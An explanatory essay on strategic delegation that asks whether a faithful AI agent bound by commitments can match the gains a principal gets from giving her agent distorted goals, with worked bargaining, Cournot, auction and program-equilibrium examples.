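# Whether a faithful AI agent can gain from commitment without being given distorted goals

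## The case for giving an agent distorted goals, and the objection to it

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to someone else partly because of how others will respond to that person. A seller may leave the haggling to a notoriously stubborn broker, and a firm's owners may hire a manager who cares more about market share than they do. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1950s. Software agents that bid, trade and negotiate for their users have brought new interest to the subject.

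A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and a faithful agent is one that tries to do what its principal really wants. The theory of delegation includes an argument for instead giving the agent a distorted objective, which is a goal that deliberately differs from the principal's. Rivals adjust to the agent they expect to meet, so a principal can sometimes do better with an agent whose goals visibly differ from her own. The objection is that this advantage comes from how the agent plays rather than what it wants, and a faithful agent could bind itself to the same tough behaviour.

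### One bargain and three agents

Suppose a rival makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the principal's agent. The rival can propose a poor split, which gives the rival 2 and the principal 1, or a good split, which gives the rival 1 and the principal 2. If the agent refuses, the rival and the principal both get 0. The rival cares only about its own payoff and knows what sort of agent it faces.

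A faithful agent accepts the poor split because 1 is better than 0, and it would accept the good one too. The rival foresees this and offers the poor split, so the principal gets 1.

Now suppose the principal gives her agent an objective that scores the poor split at −1 and otherwise matches her own. The agent would refuse the poor split, because refusal scores 0. The rival gets nothing if it offers the poor split and 1 if it offers the good split, so it offers the good split. The principal then gets 2 by her own preferences. The agent never has to refuse an offer, and the distortion doesn't reduce her payoff.

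The objection changes one thing in the story. The agent remains faithful but loses the option of accepting the poor split, and the rival sees this happen. The rival faces the same choice as before and offers the good split.

| Agent | Reply to the poor split | Reply to the good split | Rival offers | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, free to choose | accepts | accepts | poor split | 1 |
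| Distorted objective | refuses | accepts | good split | 2 |
| Faithful, bound to refuse the poor split | refuses | accepts | good split | 2 |

The last two agents have different objectives, meaning that they rank outcomes differently, but they have the same strategy. A strategy is a complete rule for what a player does in each situation it may face; *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes it as a plan "for all observable contingencies". A commitment is a restriction on one's own later choices, made so that others will respond to it. Here the distorted objective and the commitment produce the same strategy, and the rival responds to that strategy.

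The commitment benefit is what the principal gains because the rival changes its behaviour, which here is 2 − 1 = 1. Her Stackelberg payoff, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the most she could get by committing first, visibly and irrevocably, if the rival then chose its own best response. Here that payoff is 2, and both the second and the third agent reach it.

A free faithful agent does not get the good split because its threat to refuse the poor one is not believable. A best response is the choice that serves a player best given what the others do, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. "Offer the good split" and "accept only the good split" form a Nash equilibrium under the principal's true payoffs, since the rival would lose by switching to the poor split and the principal already gets her 2. But this equilibrium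 depends on a refusal that a free faithful agent would not carry out if the rival did offer the poor split. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats, and in the only one in this game, the rival offers the poor split and the agent accepts any offer. The principal therefore needs a way to make the refusal believable, either by giving the agent a distorted objective so that it prefers to refuse, or by binding it so that it cannot accept.

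### Schelling's delegates

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, which made commitment a central topic of game theory, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) observed that an agent can strengthen a bargaining position in at least two ways. The principal may give the agent instructions that are hard or impossible to change, and let the other side see this. Or she may bring in an agent with incentives of its own. Schelling's example of the second is a car insurance company, which can threaten to sue more effectively than a private citizen because it has to protect its reputation for later accidents. Only the second way requires the agent's goals to differ from the principal's.

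The essay also contains a device that fits neither description neatly. A buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 wants to pay only $16,000, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so he would rather walk away, and the seller can see this. (The seller may try to buy off the third party, which is one form of renegotiation.) The bet changes the buyer's circumstances but not his tastes. An agent acting faithfully for this buyer would therefore turn down $17,000 without any lock on its conduct or distortion of its goals.

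Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, made a stronger case for agents with different goals. A decision-maker who might shrink from a response can make it believable by conspicuously giving authority to a military commander of known motivation, or by using thugs to collect extortion money. It can therefore be rational to "select irrational partners or agents". Schelling illustrated this with a small game in which Column moves first and Row replies, unless Row has irreversibly handed the reply to a delegate who has a stake in the outcome.

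| Reply | Column has played I | Column has played II |
|---|---|---|
| i | Row 5, Column 3, delegate 2 | Row 0, Column 2, delegate 1 |
| ii | Row 0, Column 4, delegate 1 | Row 1, Column 5, delegate 0 |

If Row replies in person, Row answers I with i and II with ii. Column would get 3 from I and 5 from II, so Column plays II and Row gets 1. The delegate does better with i whatever Column has done, so Column now expects 3 from I and 2 from II. Column therefore plays I, and Row gets 5. Schelling adds that if Row paid the delegate's share from Row's own winnings, Row would still end with 3 instead of 1.

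Row needs an agent who will play i every time, but this does not prove that the agent must have different interests from Row's. An agent who shares Row's interests but is under irrevocable orders to play i brings in the same 5, and Row does not have to give away 2 of it. Whether Row can give such orders, and what Row would have to give up to do so, depends on institutions and technology, which the matrix does not describe.

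John Vickers (1985), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) and Steven Sklivas (1987) formalised the argument by modelling competition between a few large firms. In their models, owners choose their managers' incentives before the managers compete. An owner can gain by rewarding something other than profit, because this can make her manager more aggressive, which may lead the rival firm to hold back. People usually have these models in mind when they say that a principal should not want an agent exactly like herself.

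### From managers to AI agents

The nearest term to faithfulness in AI research is intent alignment. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI system intent-aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do", a definition he had published in April 2018. The definition covers an agent's motive, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its principal likes them is still aligned if it was trying to get what she wanted. An aligned agent can also be a poor negotiator.

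Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, make the same separation formally. They measure alignment by how closely the agent's preferences match the principal's, and capability by how close the agent comes to a best response, and they require that any degree of one be possible with any degree of the other. By this measure, an agent with its principal's exact preferences and an unbreakable order to refuse poor splits is perfectly aligned. They also note in passing that a player can gain by restricting its own options to make an opponent back down, though they do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents.

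In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) show that users generally have an incentive to give their own software agents false figures. Each user enters private figures, such as costs or valuations, into a learning agent that then plays a game many times on their behalf. The agents minimise regret, the gap between what an agent has earned and what the best single action would have earned over the same rounds. In one game, a player has an action that is better for her whatever the other side does, and honest reporting earns her 2. If she overstates one of her payoffs, her agent starts to play the other action some of the time, the opposing agent adapts, and her true payoff climbs towards 3.5 as the overstatement grows. A firm that understates its production costs to its agent can profit in a similar way.

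Kolumbus and Nisan trace the effect to the agents having no "theory of mind". Such an agent adapts to what others have done and never acts in order to change what they will do. The user does have that foresight, but she can only make the agent act on it by misreporting her goals. In the game just described, she would do equally well with an honest agent instructed to play the seemingly inferior action in slightly more than half of the rounds, since the opponent would adapt to that too. The result is therefore strong evidence against reporting truthfully to this kind of learner, which may be the only kind available to people who advertise through automated bidding tools. It is much weaker evidence against using a faithful agent that can reason about its rivals and commit.

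Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves an exact link between lying to an agent and bad play, in a narrower setting where the other side's agents are fixed. The most a user can gain by misdescribing herself to her agent equals the payoff she forgoes when it acts on an honest report instead of taking the best action she could have steered it to. Suppose an agent bids whatever value its user reports. In an auction where the winner pays her own bid, an honest report earns her nothing, because she pays exactly what the item is worth to her, and she gains by reporting less. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, the same agent already bids as well as it can, so honesty is optimal. This result supports the objection only up to a point, because with the other side's agents fixed, nobody responds to the user's choice of agent, and that response is the whole source of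 the gain in the two-offer bargain.

The AI literature considers both distorted goals and commitment. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) contrasts earlier work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who consider giving delegated agents new utility functions, with commitments that others can verify afterwards. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats the ability to commit, if used carefully, as a general advantage to whoever has it. It adds that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a further reason to delegate to machines. The conclusion that a faithful AI agent is a losing choice wherever there is competition is an inference from the economics of delegation, and it depends on the extra assumption that faithful agents cannot commit.

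### Two readings of faithfulness

Whether that premise is true depends a lot on what "faithful" means. Suppose that in the two-offer bargain the rival offers the poor split anyway, by mistake or as a test. At that moment the principal would rather accept and get 1 than refuse and get 0, but at the outset she would have chosen an agent that refuses. The phrase "what you want it to do" doesn't specify a time, so it is unclear which of these wishes counts.

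An agent is faithful act by act if it always does what the principal would want at that moment. It is faithful to the plan if it follows the plan she would have chosen at the start, even when a later step seems to leave her worse off. When offered the poor split, the first kind of agent accepts and the second refuses.

An agent that is faithful act by act can still make a commitment. Before the rival moves, the principal wants to remove the option of accepting a poor split, so the agent will help to remove it. It cannot rely on its own later resolve, so it needs a commitment device. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "hard" devices, which remove options, from "soft" ones, which change the incentives for using them. The bet on the house is a soft device, while an order that nobody can countermand in time is a hard one. An agent that is faithful to the plan could in principle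 do without either, because the plan itself requires it to refuse. This works only if the rival believes the agent will refuse and the principal, facing a certain loss of 1, does not step in.

Much of the argument is misdirected because it confuses being faithful act by act with being faithful to a plan. The case for distorted goals is correct about an agent that is faithful act by act and has no way to commit itself. It fails if that agent has a reliable commitment device, or if the agent is instead known to be faithful to the plan. One attraction of a distorted objective is that the agent wants to carry out its threat when the threat is tested.

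### What has to be checked

The objection looks easy in the two-offer bargain because that bargain assumes a great deal. Someone choosing between distorting the agent's goals and binding the agent has to check each assumption, starting with the size of the gain. The gain was 1 in the example, but it is 0 against a rival that cannot respond to the agent, and then there is no reason to do either.

If distorting an agent's goals brings a gain, the next question is whether binding a faithful agent would bring the same gain. "Refuse the poor split" is a conditional commitment, since what it requires depends on what the other side does, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* warns that conditional commitments made by one party alone are typically much harder to construct than unconditional ones. The other side must also be able to see and understand the commitment, which Schelling otherwise calls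 a needless surrender of flexibility. A distorted objective hidden in an agent's software has the same problem.

A commitment that rivals can see must also hold when keeping it leaves the principal worse off. If she would get 0 by keeping it and 1 by dropping it, she has a strong reason to release her agent from it, and a rival who expects this will still offer the poor split. The principal must also be able to write the commitment down in advance. This is easy when only two offers are possible, but a real negotiation may produce proposals that nobody thought to list.

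An agent with a distorted objective still has it after the bargain is over, and may pursue it where the principal would not want it to. Binding the agent is also risky. In Schelling's example, two people bargain by letter, and each signs an irrevocable demand before the other's arrives. The demands are incompatible, so there is no sale.

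## Measuring what a distorted objective gains

The two-offer bargain had a gain of 1, but we can't tell from its round numbers how large such gains usually are. Kolumbus and Nisan work through the figures for a more informative example, a standard model of two competing firms. The firms make the same product, and each chooses how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output and every unit costs 1/2 to make, so a firm that produces q while its rival produces r earns q × (1/2 − q − r). Economists call this Cournot competition, after Augustin Cournot, who published the idea in 1838.

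Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs and lets the agent decide how much to produce. If both firms report the true cost, an agent's best response to a rival output of r is to produce (1/2 − r)/2. Both agents are best-responding when each produces 1/6. The price is then 2/3, which is 1/6 above the unit cost, so each firm earns 1/36.

Now suppose firm 1 tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8. This makes production look more profitable than it is, so the agent produces 1/4. Firm 2's agent still has the true cost, and it cuts its output from 1/6 to 1/8 because firm 1's extra output lowers the price. The price is 5/8, firm 1's true margin is 1/8, and it earns 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 12.5 per cent more than before. Firm 2's profit drops from 1/36 to 1/64.

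Firm 1 gains only because firm 2 responds by producing less. If firm 1 had produced 1/4 while firm 2 kept producing 1/6, firm 1 would have earned only 1/48, so overproduction alone costs it 1/144. Firm 2's cut in output raises the price by 1/24 on every unit firm 1 sells, which adds 1/96 to firm 1's profit. Firm 1's net gain is therefore 1/96 − 1/144 = 1/288.

It is also the most firm 1 can gain against this rival. Whatever objective firm 1 gives its agent, firm 2 ends up producing its best response to firm 1's output, and firm 1 does best against those responses by producing 1/4. So 1/32 is firm 1's Stackelberg payoff, and a faithful agent visibly committed to producing 1/4 would earn it too.

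### When both firms distort

Firm 2 has the same incentive. As long as both firms stay in the market, a firm's most profitable report is (2 − x)/4, where x is the cost its rival reports. This gives 3/8 against an honest rival. If both firms follow the rule, they end up reporting 2/5.

| Firm 1's report | Firm 2's report | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
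| 1/2 (true) | 1/2 (true) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.0278 | 0.0278 |
| 3/8 | 1/2 (true) | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.0313 | 0.0156 |
| 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 1/2 (true) | 2/5 | 2/15 | 7/30 | 0.0178 | 0.0311 |

When both firms report 2/5, each earns 1/50, 28 per cent less than if both had been honest. If only one of them switched to honest reporting, its profit would fall further, to about 0.0178. Kolumbus and Nisan compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. A principal who expects the 12.5 per cent gain is therefore assuming that her rival won't also misreport.

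The loss is avoidable when the firms have different costs. Suppose firm 1's true cost is 0.3 and firm 2's is 0.6. With honest reports, firm 1 earns about 0.111 and firm 2 barely stays in the market. If both firms may misreport, firm 1 can tell its agent that the cost is 0.2. The agent then produces enough to lower the price to 0.6, firm 2 can no longer make a profit, and firm 1 earns 0.12. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a low-cost firm gains whenever it drives its rival out in this way, and that if both firms keep producing, neither earns more than it would with honest reports.

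### Why a small distortion usually helps

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that the quantity contest is not a special case. They found that in almost every game of the kind they study, neither evolution nor market competition would eventually weed out players who pursue something other than their own payoffs. They point out that the same mathematics covers a principal who hires a delegate with different preferences.

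The derivation is short. Let x be the agent's action, y the rival's action and π(x, y) the principal's true payoff. The agent maximises π(x, y) + B(x, y, t), where t is the degree of distortion and B is zero when t is zero. B might represent spite towards the rival, for example, or overconfidence about the agent's own prospects. For each t the two sides reach an equilibrium with actions x(t) and y(t), and the principal's true payoff is f(t) = π(x(t), y(t)). The effect of introducing a little distortion is then

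f′(0) = (∂π/∂x) × x′(0) + (∂π/∂y) × y′(0).

The first term is the effect of the agent's own changed action. An undistorted agent has already chosen x to maximise π, so at t = 0 the slope ∂π/∂x is zero and this term disappears. This is the first-order condition for a maximum: near the top of a smooth hill, a small step sideways hardly changes one's height. What remains is

f′(0) = (∂π/∂y) × y′(0),

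which is the amount that the rival's action matters to the principal, multiplied by the amount that the distortion moves it. If neither factor is zero, a small distortion in one direction or the other raises the principal's payoff.

In the quantity contest, let t be the amount by which firm 1 understates its cost. Each extra unit firm 2 makes lowers the price on firm 1's 1/6 units, so ∂π/∂y is −1/6. Firm 2 reduces its output by t/3, so y′(0) is −1/3, and the product is 1/18. When t is 0.01, firm 1 loses about 0.00004 by overproducing and gains about 0.00058 because firm 2 produces less.

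The loss grows with the square of t, so it eventually exceeds the gain. Firm 1's full payoff is 1/36 + t/18 − 2t²/9, which is highest at t = 1/8, where the reported cost is 3/8. At t = 1/4 the net gain is zero, and a firm that understates its cost by more than that would have done better with an honest agent.

Distorting the objective in the wrong direction also makes the principal worse off. If firm 1 overstates its cost by 0.01, its agent produces less, firm 2 expands, and firm 1 loses about 0.00058. In a companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) work out which direction helps in symmetric games. It depends on whether more of the rival's action helps or hurts the principal, and on whether the rival does more or less of it when her agent does more. When firms compete on quantity, the principal benefits from an aggressive agent because the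 rival's output hurts her and the rival produces less when her agent produces more. When firms compete on price, a rival's higher price usually helps and rivals tend to follow a price rise, so the principal wants an agent that favors higher prices than she does. An agent known for price-cutting would make her worse off.

The remaining step in the proof is to show that f′(0) is rarely zero. Heifetz and colleagues prove that it is nonzero for "generic" combinations of payoffs and distortions, meaning all but a mathematically negligible set. If f′(0) happens to be zero, an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs will normally make it nonzero. But it can still be zero in a particular case. For example, two firms that sell in unrelated markets have f′(0) = 0 because neither responds to the other, and someone choosing an agent may well be in a similar situation.

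The theorem also assumes that actions vary continuously, that the equilibrium is not at the edge of the available range, and that each side responds to the other's actual objective (whether rivals can see that objective is a separate problem). The two-offer bargain does not meet the first condition. If the principal lowers her agent's score for the poor split from 1 to 0.5, the agent still accepts it and the rival still offers it. Her payoff changes only when the score falls below 0, and then it jumps from 1 to 2. In games with a few discrete choices, distortion can therefore produce large gains that the derivative at t = 0 does not show.

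### What the theorem does and does not prove

Suppose that both principals have faithful agents that cannot bind themselves. The theorem implies that either principal could usually do better by switching to an agent with some distorted objective, so two such faithful agents are usually not an equilibrium in the choice of agents. This contradicts the view that a principal can do no better than an agent that shares her exact objective.

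It does not prove that the true objective is strictly dominated, which would require some distorted objective to do better whatever agent the rival sends. In the quantity contest, for example, suppose firm 2 tells its agent that production costs nothing. If firm 1 is honest, firm 2's agent produces 1/2, the price falls to 1/2, and firm 1's agent produces nothing. Any understatement of its costs would make firm 1's agent sell at a loss, so honesty is firm 1's best reply. Honesty is also best when firm 2's costs are so high that it would stay out of the market anyway, because firm 1 then has no rival output to reduce.

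In their companion paper, Heifetz and colleagues get a stronger result for a class of linear contests in which two products may be imperfect substitutes. They discard every degree of distortion that does worse than some alternative against all the degrees still in play, then repeat this with the remaining degrees. Only one degree survives, and it is zero only if the two sides have no effect on each other. With the figures used above, this degree approaches an understatement of 1/10 as the products become perfect substitutes, which is the report of 2/5 that both firms reached earlier. So in these contests, reporting honestly is a mistake against a rival who also reasons well about what to report. The argument requires that the games have a single equilibrium and that the players respond fairly mildly to each other, and it doesn't carry over to games in general.

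The theorem also does not cover faithful agents that can bind themselves. Its undistorted player maximises its true payoff given what the rival does and cannot commit to an action. This player is the free faithful agent from the two-offer bargain, and the theorem shows that it usually gets less than it could. The derivation gives some support to the objection, because nothing in the formula requires the agent to want something different. All of the first-order gain comes through y′(0), the rival's response, and the rival would respond in the same way to anything else that changed the agent's behaviour as reliably.

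### Agents that learn but do not anticipate

Heifetz and colleagues assume that both sides reach an equilibrium for the objectives they have. Kolumbus and Nisan's regret-minimising agents reach one by trial and error, so a rival's agent can respond to the lie without knowing about it. In the quantity contest above, one of their examples, the agents' average behaviour settles at the equilibrium for the reported costs.

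The effect of the lie is clearer in the game where one user has a dominant action. Her better action gives her a payoff of 2 or 4, depending on what the opponent does, and her other action gives her 1 or 3, always 1 less against the same reply. If she reports her payoffs truthfully, her agent learns to play the better action every time, the opponent's agent learns its own best reply, and she gets 2. If she instead reports the payoff of 1 as 5, her agent plays the worse action half of the time, but the opponent's agent chooses the reply that is better for her in three-quarters of the rounds, which raises her true average payoff to 3.

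The further increase towards 3.5 depends on the other user staying honest. If the other user also misreports, there is an approximate equilibrium in which her payoff approaches 3 and the opponent's approaches 4. Both are better off than with honest reports, whereas in the quantity contest both were worse off.

A third case falls in between. In a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, honest users earn 1/5 and 1/3 on average. The first user can raise her payoff to 1/3 by reporting a payoff of 2 as 1, if the second user keeps reporting honestly. Once both settle on their best reports, they again earn 1/5 and 1/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that users always return to their honest payoffs in two-action games where the players' interests are opposed in this way. A user's gain from distorting alone therefore doesn't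 show whether she will still be ahead once others distort their reports too.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove a general theorem about any game with a dominant action. If the user would earn more by moving first and having her opponent respond than by reporting honestly to her agent, she can always gain by lying to the agent, provided she has enough freedom over what to report. In the proof, she tells the agent that her Stackelberg action, the one she would choose if she moved first, is best whatever the opponent does. The agent then plays only that action, and the opponent's agent adapts to it.

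That proof weakens the theorem as an argument against faithful agents, because ordering the agent to play the Stackelberg action would have had the same effect. As in the example, the distorted objective only makes up for the agent's lack of foresight.

### When rivals cannot respond

Dube holds the other side's agents fixed, so rivals cannot respond. The most a user can then gain by lying is what her agent forgoes by acting on an honest report, which Dube calls the agent's within-range regret.

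A report affects the user only through the action it produces, so finding the best report means finding the best action that any report can produce. She gains nothing by lying if and only if the agent already takes that action when she reports honestly. An agent that takes the same action whatever she reports meets this condition, but it may still be useless.

A numerical example shows what a positive gain means in Dube's auctions, where the agent bids whatever value its user reports. Suppose the item is worth 0.8 to the user and a single competing bid is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. If the winner pays their own bid, an honest report earns the user nothing. Her best report is 0.4, which wins 40 per cent of the time at a profit of 0.4, or 0.16 on average. If the winner pays the competing bid instead, an honest report earns 0.32 on average and no lie can improve on it.

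The gain of 0.16 arises because her agent bids badly in auctions where the winner pays their own bid. It does not come from commitment, since the competing bid is drawn from the same distribution whatever she reports. She would gain just as much from a competent faithful agent that knew her true value and bid 0.4.

Regret-minimising agents reverse the advice for the two auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan found in a companion study that users of these agents prefer to report their values honestly when the winner pays her own bid, and can gain by misreporting when she pays the second-highest. In a second-price auction, no bid beats one's true value if the other bids stay the same, so any gain from misreporting must come from a change in how the other agents bid.

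These results suggest a way to find the source of a reported gain. A researcher can first change the agent's behaviour while holding the rival's fixed, then let the rival respond, and measure how the principal's true payoff changes at each step.

| Case | Payoff with honest agent | Change from agent's own behaviour | Change from rival's response | Payoff with distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-offer bargain | 1 | −1 | +2 | 2 |
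| Quantity contest, reported cost 3/8 | 1/36 | −1/144 | +1/96 | 1/32 |
| Dominant-action game, payoff of 1 reported as 5 | 2 | −1/2 | +3/2 | 3 |
| Auction where the winner pays her own bid, value 0.8 reported as 0.4 | 0 | +0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

If a gain comes from the agent's own behaviour, as in the auction, the honest agent was playing badly and the obvious remedy is a better agent. In the other three cases, the distorted agent plays worse than the honest one against an unchanged rival. The principal gains only because the rival gives way, and loses if it does not. For example, firm 2's output might stay at 1/6 because a contract requires it or because its agent never adjusts. A report of 3/8 then leads firm 1's agent to produce 11/48, and firm 1 earns about 0.024, roughly 14 per cent less than it would have earned with an honest report.

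## Binding a faithful agent to the same behaviour

In the quantity contest, firm 1 earned 1/32 by misreporting its cost. A faithful agent visibly bound to produce 1/4 earns the firm the same amount, because firm 2's best response to that output is 1/8 whatever firm 1's agent believes about costs.

The same reasoning applies to any game in which only one principal distorts her agent's goals. The distortion affects the rival only through the strategy s that the agent ends up playing, and a rival that understands the agent will choose a best response to s. If the principal visibly binds a faithful agent to s instead, the rival has the same best responses. The principal's payoff depends on what the two sides do, not on why her agent does it, so she gets the same result.

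An exception arises when the rival has several best responses to s, because it may pick one against a distorted agent and another against a bound one. This can happen in Kolumbus and Nisan's dominant-action game, where the misinformed agent's even mixture of actions left the opponent indifferent between its two replies. A bound agent that played the same mixture might get the favourable reply less often. Binding it to play the worse action slightly more than half the time would break the tie in the user's favour.

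Binding can also do better than distortion when the available distortions cannot produce every strategy. Suppose firm 2 has to choose its output first and firm 1's agent then replies. With an honest agent, firm 1 earns 1/64. If firm 1 can only misreport its cost, its best report is 1/3, and it earns 1/48. Now suppose it binds a faithful agent to produce 1/4 if firm 2 produces nothing and 1/2 if firm 2 produces anything. Firm 2 would lose money on any sale, so it stays out, and firm 1 earns the monopoly profit of 1/16. An objective that rewarded the agent for punishing firm 2's sales would have the same effect. A principal who can write any objective can reward her agent for following a chosen strategy, so both methods then give her the same range of strategies.

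### When both principals commit

Gaining from commitment is harder when both firms can commit. If they bind their agents to fixed quantities at the same time, they are playing the original quantity contest one step earlier. Each firm wants its quantity to be a best response to the other's, so both choose 1/6 and each earn 1/36. If both instead bind their agents to 1/4, each hoping the other will give way, the price falls to 1/2 and neither earns anything.

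A distorted agent is more flexible than a commitment to a fixed quantity because it adjusts its output to the agent it competes against. An agent with a reported cost of x produces (1 − 2x + y)/3 against an agent with a reported cost of y, as long as both firms stay in the market.

Faithful agents can follow this formula too. Each firm publicly files a number, and its agent must produce (1 − 2x + y)/3, where x is its own firm's number and y is the other firm's. The agents know the true cost, and the numbers only determine how much they produce. For any pair of numbers, the firms produce and earn what they would with misinformed agents. Their incentives are therefore the same, so both file 2/5 and earn 1/50.

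Like distorting an agent's goals, this conditional commitment benefits a firm that uses it alone but harms both firms when both use it. Other conditional commitments can give both firms more than they would earn with honest agents.

### Programs that read each other

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard test case. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two free faithful agents both defect.

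Binding one agent to cooperate makes things worse for its principal, since the other agent will exploit it. She wants an agent that cooperates only if the other one does. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, made this condition precise by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

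Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Both players still prefer to exploit a cooperator, and neither program contains a false account of its user's preferences.

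The construction extends to other games. Every player has a floor, the lowest payoff the others can hold her to if she responds as well as she can. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any payoffs the players could get by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, provided everyone gets at least her floor. The program plays its part in the agreed outcome if all the texts match, and otherwise holds the deviating player to her floor.

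Exact matching is fragile, because an extra space or a different variable name is enough to turn cooperation into defection. One alternative is a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none within a set length. When two copies of this program meet, each seems to need a proof of its own cooperation before it can cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Critch, Dennis and Russell showing that the two copies do cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough. It is provable that if a short proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs will find it and cooperate. By a version of Löb's theorem, a proof of that conditional statement yields a proof of mutual cooperation.

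Another approach is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. Two programs that simulate each other could go on forever, but they will stop if each has a small random chance of acting without running a simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, even if the opponents' code differs.

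### Conditions that do not go in circles

Many conditional commitments fail to determine a single outcome when combined. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their promises.

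Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting a commitment depend on the other side's commitment device but not on the action that device produces. For example, a shop can promise to beat the price printed in a competitor's advertisement, because that price is fixed before either shop works out what it will charge. Each device then has one definite response to every possible opposing device, so the outcome is always well defined.

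They illustrate the idea with a divorce that has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, hire a flexible lawyer or act without one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they get the cooperative settlement without either lawyer having to care about the other's client. Neither spouse has a reason to switch, because the other's lawyer would then be aggressive.

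Kalai and colleagues generalise this example in their commitment folk theorem. A folk theorem shows that a game can have a very wide range of equilibrium payoffs. Theirs shows that for any two-player game with a finite number of actions, there is a set of devices that can support every achievable pair of payoffs at or above the players' floors, without forcing anyone to use one. They say that the extension to infinitely many actions, as in the quantity contest, is straightforward.

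Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, Kalai and colleagues' theorem also covers outcomes that require the players to randomise together. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give them 5 each on average. If they randomise separately, the most they can both get is 3.125 on average, by each fighting with probability 5/8. In Kalai and colleagues' construction, each player's device includes a number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to decide who fights. Neither player can bias the draw as long as the other has picked a number at random.

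### What conditional commitments can achieve

In the quantity contest, the two firms earn the most in total if they produce 1/4 between them. Suppose each binds its agent to produce 1/8 if the other firm has adopted the same rule and 1/6 otherwise. When both adopt the rule, the price is 3/4 and each earns 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32. If one firm adopts anything else, the other produces 1/6. The first firm's best response is also 1/6, which earns it 1/36, less than the 1/32 it would earn under the rule, so neither firm gains by switching.

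| What the firms send | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Two free faithful agents | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 each |
| One agent bound to 1/4, one free faithful agent | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| Two agents bound to fixed quantities chosen at the same time | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 each |
| Two misinformed agents, each with a reported cost of 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 1/50 each |
| Two agents bound to the conditional rule | 1/8 and 1/8 | 1/32 each |

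The conditional rule is necessary because each firm could otherwise earn more by producing more. If firm 2 were bound unconditionally to 1/8, firm 1 could produce 3/16 and earn about 0.035. The arrangement is also a cartel, and the firms gain at their customers' expense.

The folk theorem also covers most of the two-sided case, where both principals choose distorted objectives. Any equilibrium in this case must give each principal at least her floor, because she could have secured that much by sending a faithful agent that responds as well as possible to the rival's agent. Conditional commitments can support all payoffs that give both principals at least their floors, including every payoff they could reach by competing in distorted objectives.

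Distorted objectives can also support cooperation. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) found that when principals hire delegates under contracts that everyone can see, any Pareto optimal outcome (one that cannot be improved for one player without hurting another) can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. Their main example is also two firms competing over quantity. Kalai and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, as covering outcomes without randomisation that both players prefer to some equilibrium without randomisation, so it does not apply to games that lack such an equilibrium.

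In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) call the two methods incentive delegation, which works through the delegate's rewards, and instructive delegation, which works through the delegate's orders. Both can lead to cooperation when rivals can see the arrangement, so someone who wants cooperation does not have to distort her agent's goals.

### Too many equilibria

The theorem permits almost any outcome, so it does little to predict which one will occur. The firms could agree to produce 1/8 each, but similar rules could support an uneven split in which one firm takes nearly all the profit. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection remains a program equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues note, because a program that always defects is a best response to another that does the same. The equivalence therefore shows that a bound faithful agent can get a given result but doesn't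 guarantee that it will.

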